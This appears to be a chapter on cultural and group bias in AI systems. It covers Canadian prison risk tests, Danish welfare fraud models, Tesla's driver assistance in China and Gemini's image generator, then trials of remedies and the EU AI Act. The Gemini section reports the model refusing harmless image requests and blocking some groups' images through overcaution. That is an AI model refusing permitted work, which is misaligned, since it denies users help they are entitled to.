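Some hospitals and universities have let researchers count their systems' errors, but most operators have not. The public knows about other systems largely from court records, campaigners' investigations, journalism and companies' own apologies. Four such cases, from Canadian prisons, the Danish welfare system, Chinese roads and an American image generator, are documented well enough to examine closely.

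### Risk tests in Canadian prisons

The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the country's federal prisons, uses standard tests to estimate how dangerous a prisoner is. Jeffrey Ewert, who is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five of the tests in *Ewert v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2018.

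None of the five is AI in the modern sense. One is a checklist that scores psychopathy and that assessors also use to predict reoffending. The other four estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Three of those are *actuarial*, meaning they base the estimate on what earlier offenders with similar characteristics went on to do. Like a trained classifier, all five rely on the assumption that a score means the same for a new person as it did for the people on whom the developers built and tested the tool.

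Those people were predominantly non-Indigenous. Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert, warned of "cross-cultural variance", where a test's reliability or validity depends on the cultural background of the person being assessed. Suppose 40% of non-Indigenous prisoners with a certain score reoffend, but only 25% of Indigenous prisoners with the same score do. The test would overestimate the Indigenous prisoners' risk, even if reoffending rose with scores in both groups. The test could also underestimate risk, which the court pointed out would endanger the public.

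An overestimated score can harm a prisoner. The trial judge found that the scores were one factor in decisions about Ewert's security classification, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend him for parole, although he had waived every parole hearing for which he was eligible. The court also cited reports that Indigenous prisoners are more likely to receive high security classifications and serve more of their sentences before a first release. Those gaps have many possible causes besides the five tests.

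Ewert first complained in April 2000. The prison service acknowledged that there were open questions about the tests and that it knew of no research validating them for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an opinion from an independent body, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint, saying it was already reviewing its assessment tools. Judges dismissed his first lawsuit partly because of that review, and by the time of his second, there was no evidence that the service had finished it. At that trial, the government's expert testified that the tests were valid and free of cultural bias, but the judge gave her evidence little weight.

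By seven votes to two, the Supreme Court ruled that the service had broken a statute requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The majority counted test scores as information. Ewert had to prove only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check his scores, not that they were wrong. The service had known about the concerns for years, and research would have been feasible. It had studied some other tests and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. To keep using the five tests, it would have to research whether and how far they vary between cultures. The ruling did not overturn any decision about Ewert.

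Justices Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté dissented. They read "information" as facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, so under this statute the service would have to record a score correctly but would not have to validate the test. They also asked whether the service would need separate research on Métis people, on people who live on and off reserves, and on men and women, and how valid a test must be before it counts as accurate. The majority did not try to answer these questions in advance. Anyone who tests an AI system for a new setting faces the same questions, because every population can be divided further.

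Nobody in the case proved that risk tests are biased against Indigenous people. Hart thought some cultural bias more likely than not, but could not say whether it was "subtle and tolerable" or "profound and intolerable". A 2013 study had suggested that the psychopathy checklist does predict reoffending among Indigenous offenders, although Hart discounted it, partly because its sample was small. All nine justices rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian constitution, which would have required stronger evidence. The trial ended in 2015, so the ruling does not reflect later validation studies. The ruling is good authority for a duty to check a tool before relying on it for a new group.

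### Unusual households in Denmark

By 2019, Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays many of Denmark's benefits, was using about 60 models to flag possible fraud and error. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) draws on interviews and on partly redacted documents about four of the models.

| Model | What it looks for | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Really Single | People who claim a single person's pension supplement or child allowance but may have a partner | Picks out claimants who differ most from the others |
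| Model Abroad | People who may have left Denmark without telling the agency | Scores each person's ties to other countries |
| Fictitious employment | False claims for maternity pay | Learns from about 30 known cases of fraud |
| Unusual sickness absence | Suspicious patterns of sick leave | Groups similar claimants to reveal unusual patterns |

The Really Single model uses a method called an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits claimants into groups by facts such as their income or the size of their home. Anyone who can be separated from everyone else in a few splits counts as unusual. The method does not need labelled cases of past fraud. It relies on the assumption that unusual living patterns are suspicious, and what counts as usual depends on how most claimants live.

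In this case, the settings differ within one country. Amnesty International cites a 2022 study by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter, which found that 3% of older people from the Danish majority share a home with children and grandchildren, compared with 14% of older Arabs, 22% of older people from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. A model that flagged all such households would flag the Pakistani group nearly 14 times as often as the majority, much as the invented welfare office flagged the group with more multi-generation households.

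Living with relatives does not necessarily make someone ineligible. The agency's guidelines define cohabiting as sharing a household, and the financial and practical advantages of a couple, with a person "with whom it is possible to marry". Read literally, this definition does not cover a widow who lives with her son's family. But the guidelines also say that there are "no fixed boundaries" between single and cohabiting, and that people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. So even a caseworker with all the facts may have trouble deciding whether someone is cohabiting.

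A claimant who is wrongly flagged faces an intrusive investigation and perhaps a delayed payment. One man told Amnesty International that after his wife moved to a nursing home because of a disability, his municipality asked whether they were separated. They had been married for about 46 years, and he had to sign a letter confirming that they intended to stay married. His case shows how badly a standard idea of a household can fit a real one. It is not evidence against the model, because investigations also begin with routine checks and neighbours' tip-offs, and nothing in his account indicates that an algorithm selected him.

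The agency disclosed that 54% of the Really Single cases its investigators opened in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. The false positive rate can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on the number of innocent claimants whom nobody investigated. Nor is the figure evidence of unfairness between groups. In the invented office, 60% of flags were wrong even in the training setting, where both groups had the same error rates. Amnesty International demands that the agency ensure false positives do not occur, but no model that works from uncertain evidence could be guaranteed to avoid them.

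In its reply, Udbetaling Danmark rejected the finding that discrimination is built into its models, but did not explain why. It stressed that a caseworker reviews each case before the agency acts. That review can stop a wrong decision about someone's benefits, but by then the person is already under investigation. The agency also defended Model Abroad, which uses citizenship as an input. It said that citizenship has a low weight and that the model selects people only if they have weak or no ties to Denmark and medium or strong ties elsewhere. Amnesty International considers the use of citizenship discriminatory whatever its weight.

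It is unproved whether the Really Single model flags multi-generation households more often than others. The documents suggest that inputs about housing and residence weigh heavily, and officials said that an address with "far too many residents" for its size would look suspicious. But their example was 20 adults in a two-room flat, a far more extreme case than grandparents in a family house. The exact construction of the inputs is blacked out. The agency refused to share its code and data, arguing that the data are sensitive and that the details would help fraudsters. It also said that it holds no demographic data on the people the models assess and that it overwrites old lists of high-risk cases. Amnesty's researchers therefore could not compare error rates between groups. The agency could begin such a comparison without recording anyone's ethnicity, by counting flags and cleared cases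 for each type of household in its registers.

### Bus lanes and bicycle lanes in China

Tesla's driver-assistance system, known in most countries as Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and changes lanes while a human driver supervises. It relies on cameras, and Tesla trains it on video from customers' cars. *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) describes the company's hope that one system will work on any city street, whether in America, Europe or China.

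Chinese bus lanes were an early obstacle for Tesla's system. Other cars may use them only at certain hours, and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic ticket. Musk, the chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that this was one of the team's biggest challenges. According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, the system also handled local rules poorly, such as the ban on using bicycle lanes when turning. California's Vehicle Code, by contrast, requires drivers who have to cross a bicycle lane for a turn to move into it first.

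Tesla could not easily collect local examples. Musk said that China would not let the company send training video abroad and that the US government would not let it train the system in China. Hetzner reports that Tesla's engineers instead used videos of Chinese streets found on the internet. These videos can teach a system what the streets look like and how people drive, but they seldom show which manoeuvres led to a ticket. Tesla later set up a training centre in Shanghai, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), a car-news outlet.

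Automotive World reported that Tesla launched a limited version of its driver-assistance system in China on 25 February 2025. The next day, a car blogger named Chen Zhen posted a video of a night drive through Beijing in which the system's mistakes led to seven fines. Zhu's *One night in Beijing* lists the offences, including driving in bicycle lanes, crossing solid lines and going straight on from a turning lane. The owner was liable because the system only assists the driver, who remains responsible.

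Tesla responded publicly mostly by changing its product. It scrapped a planned month-long free trial after a week, and the software later reappeared, according to CarsGuide, an Australian motoring site. Electrek's *Tesla drops 'FSD' from name of its driver-assist tech in China* reports that Tesla also removed "FSD" from the system's Chinese name while regulators were taking a closer interest. Neither change proves that Tesla acted because of the fines.

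In February 2026, owners were still sharing tickets for mistakes such as entering bicycle lanes (Internet Info Agency, 2026). *Tesla's full-blown FSD version not available in China* (Ma, 2026) reported in May that the complete system still lacked official approval. On 4 December, Tesla announced an upgrade for some of its models in China, which AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) calls a major step in a long-delayed effort. The approval is only partial, according to the Chinese financial news service 智通财经 in *等了五年迎关键进展* (2026). The upgrade covers lane changes, roundabouts and junctions, requires a supervising driver and runs only on cars with Tesla's newer hardware. The approval does not show that the system now keeps out of bus lanes during restricted hours.

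It is also unproven how many of the original mistakes came from unfamiliar rules. Crossing a solid line or going straight on from a turning lane is usually illegal in America too, so the system may simply have misread the road. Zhu reports a test by Dongchedi, a Chinese car-review platform, that allows a rough comparison. Tesla's Model Y committed 34 violations and needed 24 driver interventions. Two Chinese cars, the Li Auto L7 and the AITO M9, committed 14 violations each and needed 9 and 12 interventions. If cars from companies with plenty of local data still committed 14 violations, unfamiliarity with China probably explains at most 20 of the Model Y's 34, and differences in sensors or software design could account for some of those.

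The bus lanes are a clear example of a changed legal rule, but not of unfairness between groups. Anyone who used the system ran the same risk of a fine, and no report suggests that it drove worse for some groups than for others.

### Diversity in pictures of the past

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people, and within three weeks it had switched the feature off. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog, he wrote, probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

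The company had reason to worry. Many large image datasets contain mostly white people or depict most doctors as men, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), and a system trained on them will tend to reproduce these patterns unless its developers intervene.

The rule worked when a user asked for any present-day dog walker, but not when a user asked for particular people or periods. Users posted images of a female pope, a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier, and America's Founding Fathers as Black. Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The feature lacked difference awareness, in the sense used in the tests on language models. As with the photographs in which nobody wore a hijab, tests on only football players and dog walkers would not have revealed the missing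 exception.

Raghavan also said that over time the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Michigan Public reports that it often blocked requests for images of white people, which led conservative commentators and others to accuse Google of anti-white bias.

The people most directly affected were the users who asked for these pictures and received either a false picture of history or no picture at all. People who saw the images online could also be misled or offended, though nobody lost a benefit or their liberty. Google apologised, paused the generation of all images of people and promised extensive testing before restoring it. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called completely unacceptable.

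A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fault, so Google's admission is good evidence that its tuning contributed. But Raghavan does not describe how the tuning worked. Google could have altered users' requests before they reached the image model, trained the model on more varied pictures or done something else, and each method would need a different fix. Raghavan also gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often requests for historical images went wrong or whether the model refused requests for images of one group more often than others.

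The mistake was also mostly factual, since what the Founding Fathers looked like does not depend on anyone's customs. Values matter earlier, when a company decides that pictures of unnamed people should reflect the variety of its users. Someone who shares that value can still object to the pictures of the Founding Fathers.

### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. Gemini's images, for example, showed that an effort to reduce stereotypes can produce false pictures. A case can also reveal things that no outside measurement would, such as a prison service's unkept promises or the inputs to a secret fraud model. If a company admits a mistake or a court orders it to produce documents, the case may even identify the cause.

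A single case cannot show how common a problem is, because cases get public attention for being striking. Suppose 100,000 people try a driving system and one in a thousand collects a string of fines. Those 100 drivers could easily fill the news for a week, while few of the others would post a video of a drive on which nothing went wrong. If the rate were one in ten, there would be 10,000 fined drivers, but the headlines might look much the same.

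Campaigners choose their cases deliberately. Amnesty International says it first held meetings and reviewed published material to decide whether the Danish system was a suitable case and raised human rights concerns. It then found benefit recipients to interview through organisations that work with marginalised people. This is a sensible way to look for harm, but a poor way to estimate how many claimants the system treats badly or to compare Denmark with countries that Amnesty considered but decided not to investigate.

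Because of selection, the interviews could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it. Many people who had been through fraud investigations were reluctant to talk to Amnesty International because they feared a backlash from the authorities. Danish law does not require an authority to tell people that an algorithm picked them out, so some may not have known they had anything to report.

A court case reaches judgment only if someone can keep pursuing it, and Ewert's took 18 years. Judges test evidence more thoroughly than a news report can, with experts on both sides, but they answer only the legal question in front of them. An appeal court ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tests were likely to give false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for him on the same evidence because it asked whether the prison service had checked for this problem,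 and it had not.

Which cases are known also depends on where people can obtain records. Amnesty got its documents through freedom-of-information requests, and Ewert's lawyers could question a former head of research from the prison service. An identical fraud model in a country with weak courts and no freedom-of-information law might leave no public trace, so the locations of known cases would partly reflect how open governments are.

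## Trials of remedies: what happens when local data, raters or rules are added

Case reports seldom show what would have prevented the harm. Researchers can find out by testing remedies, but the results can be hard to interpret. A remedy may fail because the researchers added the wrong thing, or succeed only because almost any extra training on a task tends to help. The most informative trials therefore compare adding local material with adding a similar amount of other material.

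### Raters from the targeted group

*ModelCitizens* includes a trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women. Half the ratings of each post came from members of the group it was about and half from outsiders. The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of the same Llama model on the same posts, changing only whose ratings they used as labels. The table shows each version's accuracy on 669 new posts, counting the group members' verdict as correct.

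| Source of the training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders together | 74.9% |
| Members of the targeted group | 75.2% |

Outsiders' labels alone produced 8 of the 10.9 points of improvement, so most of the gain came from training on the task at all. Members' labels added another 2.9 points, or about 19 posts. They beat the pooled labels by only two posts, even though the test gave members' labels an advantage by treating members' verdicts as correct.

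Even so, outsiders' labels probably could not have improved the model much more. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of all posts, so a model that copied outsiders perfectly would match members on only about 72.5% of them.

The model trained on members' ratings also did better than the original Llama on posts about groups left out of its training (74.2 against 70.1) and on two other datasets. Those comparisons left out the version trained on outsiders' ratings, so they can't show how much of the gain came from using members' ratings and how much from extra training. All the raters lived in one country, and an AI model wrote the posts, so the trial is only indirect evidence about moderation in other countries.

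*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three ways to keep existing majority-vote labels and correct for them later, using posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where raters often disagree. None recovered the accuracy lost through majority voting, and the paper argues that affected communities need to take part in the labelling itself.

Recruiting local raters is hardest where they are most needed. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech datasets in African languages, had to recruit and train native speakers because it could not find raters for those languages on the usual crowdsourcing websites. A lead for each language checked quality.

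Using raters from the community doesn't remove disagreement either. Some members of a group use a reclaimed slur, while others never accept it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that dividing raters into members and outsiders misses these differences. Using only member raters keeps outsiders from outvoting the group, but a majority vote can still override a minority of members.

### Fine-tuning on local answers

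A developer can also train a model on what people in each country say they believe. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer 31 questions as other respondents from those countries would. Each prompt described one respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

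For questions with ordered answers, they scored how close the model came to the real person:

closeness = 1 − |model's option − person's option| / (number of options − 1)

For other questions, closeness was 1 if two answers matched and 0 otherwise. A model's *alignment* was the average closeness of its answers to those of the real respondents. Its *diversity* was the average of 1 − closeness for pairs of its own answers for people from different countries. Both scores were scaled from 0 to 100.

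Fine-tuning improved alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. One version of Gemma scored 0.5, which means it gave nearly everyone the same answers. The people surveyed chose 3.6 different options per question on average, while the fine-tuned models chose between 1.1 and 1.7.

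Much of this follows from the training, which favours the most common answer, as with the pooled labels from several welfare offices. But some answers were poor even by that standard. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat". Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" for everybody, although answering "somewhat" for everybody would have scored higher.

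Leaving the American and Australian respondents out of the training produced a similar collapse, so their answers did not cause it. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. After fine-tuning, the models used a narrower and largely different set of internal units, but the researchers do not present this as proof of the cause.

Alignment can also rise on average while falling for some people. For one Nigerian profile, it fell in every model family, including a drop from 51.5 to 37.6 in the Qwen family. One profile is weak evidence of a pattern, but an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed the decline.

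A gentler adjustment may avoid some of the damage. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) scales a learned adjustment for culture by 0.7. In 15 of 16 countries, the adjusted model's output was at least as faithful to local culture as the fully fine-tuned model's, and it exaggerated cultural features less. The average gains in faithfulness were small, at 4.0% for countries in the Global South and 4.6% in the Global North.

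### Models built for India

Several developers have built models for a single country or region. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones. Some of the Indian models are fine-tuned versions of global models, so their answers to questions about customs and everyday life can be compared before and after fine-tuning.

| Global model → Indian version | Correct on India | Correct on the United States |
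|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only one of the four regionally trained models improved on questions about India. There were just 46 of these questions, so a change of two or three points amounts to about one question. The researchers asked each question 120 times, which makes the score for that question more precise but doesn't make the 46 questions more representative of Indian life. The results are good evidence that regional training added little knowledge of India, and weaker evidence that it usually reduced it.

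The Indian models did no better on opinions. On 94 questions where Indian and American public opinion differ, three of the six leaned towards American answers, and the other three leaned neither way. In another experiment, 115 Indians wrote short pieces on topics such as their favourite festival, some with text suggestions from an AI model. Suggestions from Sarvam-M, like those from GPT-4o, made their writing more Western or more exotic.

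Local data may still be useful. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially in the models' original training. The developers had mostly added text in Indian languages, which is a poor substitute for text about Indian customs. An American etiquette guide translated into Hindi would teach a model Hindi, but not how people behave at an Indian dinner table.

### Recording where the data came from

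Under the theory of pooled labels, a cheaper remedy would be to keep all the data and restore the missing record of where it came from. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *The Culture Funnel*.

They first used an AI model to tag 5.6 million texts from datasets for different stages of training. The model classed 65% of a sample of web text for early training as cultural, but only 12% of a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions and under 1% of one for teaching reasoning. The tags are rough because the model's agreement with people on what counts as cultural ranged from poor to moderate, depending on the language.

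The team then tried two remedies on a small multilingual model. For one, it trained the finished model further on only the cultural 15% of an instruction dataset. The model's accuracy on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if someone's conduct is acceptable in a given country, rose by only 0.2 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5 points.

The other remedy trained an earlier version of the model on the whole dataset, with each text tagged by location, language, subject, task and type of cultural content. NormAd accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 65.4% after training on the same texts without tags. Mathematics scores did not fall, and results on a test of social bias improved by 6 points. The score for knowledge of everyday life in different countries fell by 1 point, so the tags seem to have helped the model apply what it knew without teaching it new facts. But the tags covered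 much more than location, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

CultureManager, the system in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), separates cultures more strictly by training a small add-on to a language model for each one. When a text arrives, the model predicts which culture it belongs to and switches on the matching add-on. An AI model makes the training examples by searching the web for material about each culture and turning it into cases that resemble the task.

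The researchers tested two tasks in each of five languages, including detecting hate speech in Arabic and spam in Chinese. The table gives the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses violations or flags innocent texts. "Expanded" survey data include extra examples that an earlier method generated from the survey.

| | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Spanish | Turkish |
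|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 31.0 | 48.2 | 30.0 | 48.4 | 44.1 |
| Prompt about culture only | 56.3 | 49.3 | 27.6 | 52.6 | 57.4 |
| Survey data, one culture | 43.0 | 49.2 | 23.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Survey data, five cultures mixed | 37.6 | 48.3 | 23.6 | 45.4 | 44.5 |
| Expanded survey data, one culture | 49.7 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 53.4 | 58.5 |
| Expanded survey data, five cultures mixed | 56.6 | 49.3 | 36.4 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
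| CultureManager | 57.2 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 61.7 |

If cultures interfere with each other in training, mixing them should lower the scores. Mixing lowered them in four of five languages with the plain survey data, but with the expanded data it lowered two scores and raised three. The mixed sets contained more data, which could have hidden some interference, but the evidence for interference is less clear than the researchers suggest.

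CultureManager has the highest score in every column, but its separate add-ons may not be the reason, because its training examples also resembled the test. In Arabic, a prompt about culture did almost as well without any training. Much of the improvement in Chinese came from detecting spam, which has little to do with values. A system that chooses an add-on largely by language may also treat Algeria and Saudi Arabia alike, although surveys of everyday norms found differences between them.

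### Looking up local customs

*Retrieval* adds relevant documents to each prompt without changing the model. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tried it with web search and with a purpose-built database of cultural facts in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*.

Web search raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid without search but correctly picked "coffee" (the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club) with it. Search also gave Gemini its best results on NormAd.

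The database helped less, reaching at most 62.9% on the Ethiopian questions. It often returned text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. It was also skewed toward the United States, which was the subject of about a fifth of the entries in one source and a quarter in another.

In another test, search made Gemini choose stereotyped nationalities considerably more often. The model read that somebody was, for example, "a fighter" and had to choose a nationality or say that it was unsure. Only "unsure" counted as correct. Nine evaluators from each of ten countries also rated the model's stories set in their own country, and neither form of retrieval significantly changed the ratings. One reason was that Gemini sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story.

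Stereotyped documents can affect a model's bias on subjects they don't cover. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), a small Qwen model's score for bias about physical appearance rose from 10.8 to 23.5 when it drew on stereotyped documents about other subjects. Its score for bias about sexual orientation did not change.

All these models are old by current standards, and newer ones may assess retrieved material more critically. The trials also covered customs and general knowledge, not statutes. Retrieval should work better for statutes, which have an official text and a date, but that would need a separate test. An outdated source could still mislead a model, as the false guide did in the CultureLens experiments.

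### The European rule on local data

European Union law will soon require some developers to consider where and how their systems will be used. Article 10(4) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers the data behind high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The data must take into account the particular features of the system's intended geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), authorities presume that a system meets this requirement if the developer trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting.

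Neither rule binds developers of high-risk systems yet. The obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices, according to the law firm VdA.

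The rule addresses a real cause of error. A welfare office that bought a system from another country could ask whether the training data included households like its own claimants'. But a system trained on local files labelled using another country's manual would still learn the wrong legal rule, and the presumption in Article 42(1) does not mention who supplied the labels. The presumption also covers only Article 10(4), so a system that benefits from it could still break discrimination law.

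The Indian models are a warning, because a developer could easily describe text in ten Indian languages as data that reflect India. Testing a model on cases that local people have judged would be more convincing. In *Ewert*, Canada's Supreme Court faulted the prison service for not doing this general kind of check.

Finding unequal errors also requires data on who belongs to which group, which Denmark's benefits agency said it did not hold. The amendment may help because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

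### Where the correction tools come from

Developers who want to correct an unfair system mostly rely on published definitions, tests and methods. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) found that 48.7% of 692 papers on AI bias had a first author based in the United States. The share was 58.3% for papers on general fairness methods, which researchers in medicine and other fields borrow. India had the highest output among the underrepresented regions, with 20 first-authored papers, or about 3%.

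Some of this imbalance comes from the search, which relied mainly on English-language databases. Shrestha and colleagues think a wider search would change the size of the gap but probably not its direction. A first author's address is also an unreliable sign of their outlook, since many researchers at American universities grew up elsewhere.

Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that the count does not establish that the tools work worse outside the United States. The formula for equalized odds is the same in Kathmandu as in Boston, but the groups an auditor compares and the answers that count as right vary, and test sets have those choices built in. *ModelCitizens*, for instance, covers eight groups that its researchers considered likely targets of online abuse in North America. A test based on it would not show how a tool handles insults over caste. The concentration of authors is a good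 reason to try a correction method locally before trusting it, but only the trial could show whether the method fails.

### Whose norms a system should follow

The remedies so far mostly treat the local norm as the standard to meet, and people disagree about whether it should be.

In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness tests present Western values as universal. For example, an auditor may demand full transparency where a community regards some knowledge as its own and not for disclosure. Auditors also often treat the majority group's results as normal and everyone else's as falling short. Barcomb and colleagues consider it unfair to impose an outside standard, even with good intentions. They want communities to help define fairness instead of only labelling data, and to be free to refuse a system altogether. This position paper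 offers arguments and examples but does not test the alternative it proposes.

The opposing view is that local norms can be unjust, and that the people they hurt often had the least say in making them. Suppose landlords in a town routinely turn away Dalits, the people whom the caste system ranks lowest. A tenant-screening system trained on those landlords' decisions would closely match local custom, and better local data would only make it discriminate more accurately. Supporters of this view want human rights to set minimum standards that no custom can override. They can add that these standards are not simply imposed from abroad. India's own constitution abolished untouchability, and most governments have joined the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women, which commits them to change customs that treat either sex as inferior.

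Part of the disagreement is about what "local" means. In the Dalit example, local law and local custom conflict, so someone who wants to respect India's norms can still reject the landlords' practice. The affected community would also give a different answer from the majority. The two positions are incompatible only when a country's law, or the settled view of the people concerned, falls below the minimum standard.

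Human rights also leave many questions open. A general right to freedom of conscience does not settle whether the French or the American rule on headscarves is correct. Whoever builds human rights into a system as a minimum standard has to interpret them, and Barcomb and colleagues' complaint about outside values then applies to that interpretation.

The answer also depends on what the system is for. In the survey data Agarwal and colleagues used, 53% of Indian respondents thought military rule would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98% of its weight on "very bad". If a researcher wants the model to estimate Indian opinion, that is a serious error. If a citizen asks it whether the army should take over, many people would prefer the model's answer to the majority's. The model's answer counts as a failure in both cases if it is graded with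 a single score for "alignment with India".

Applying even a correct and harmless norm to an individual can be unfair. If 80% of people in a country keep a custom, a system that assumes everyone from there keeps it will misjudge one person in five. The CultureLens models made this mistake more often after their extra training. The risk is greatest for migrants, minorities and anyone who has abandoned a custom.

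Law and custom call for different treatment. A French school has to apply the 2004 law to every pupil, whatever she believes. A chatbot helping someone plan a birthday party doesn't have to enforce Indonesia's custom about presents. It can mention the custom and then go along with a host who would rather open presents straight away.
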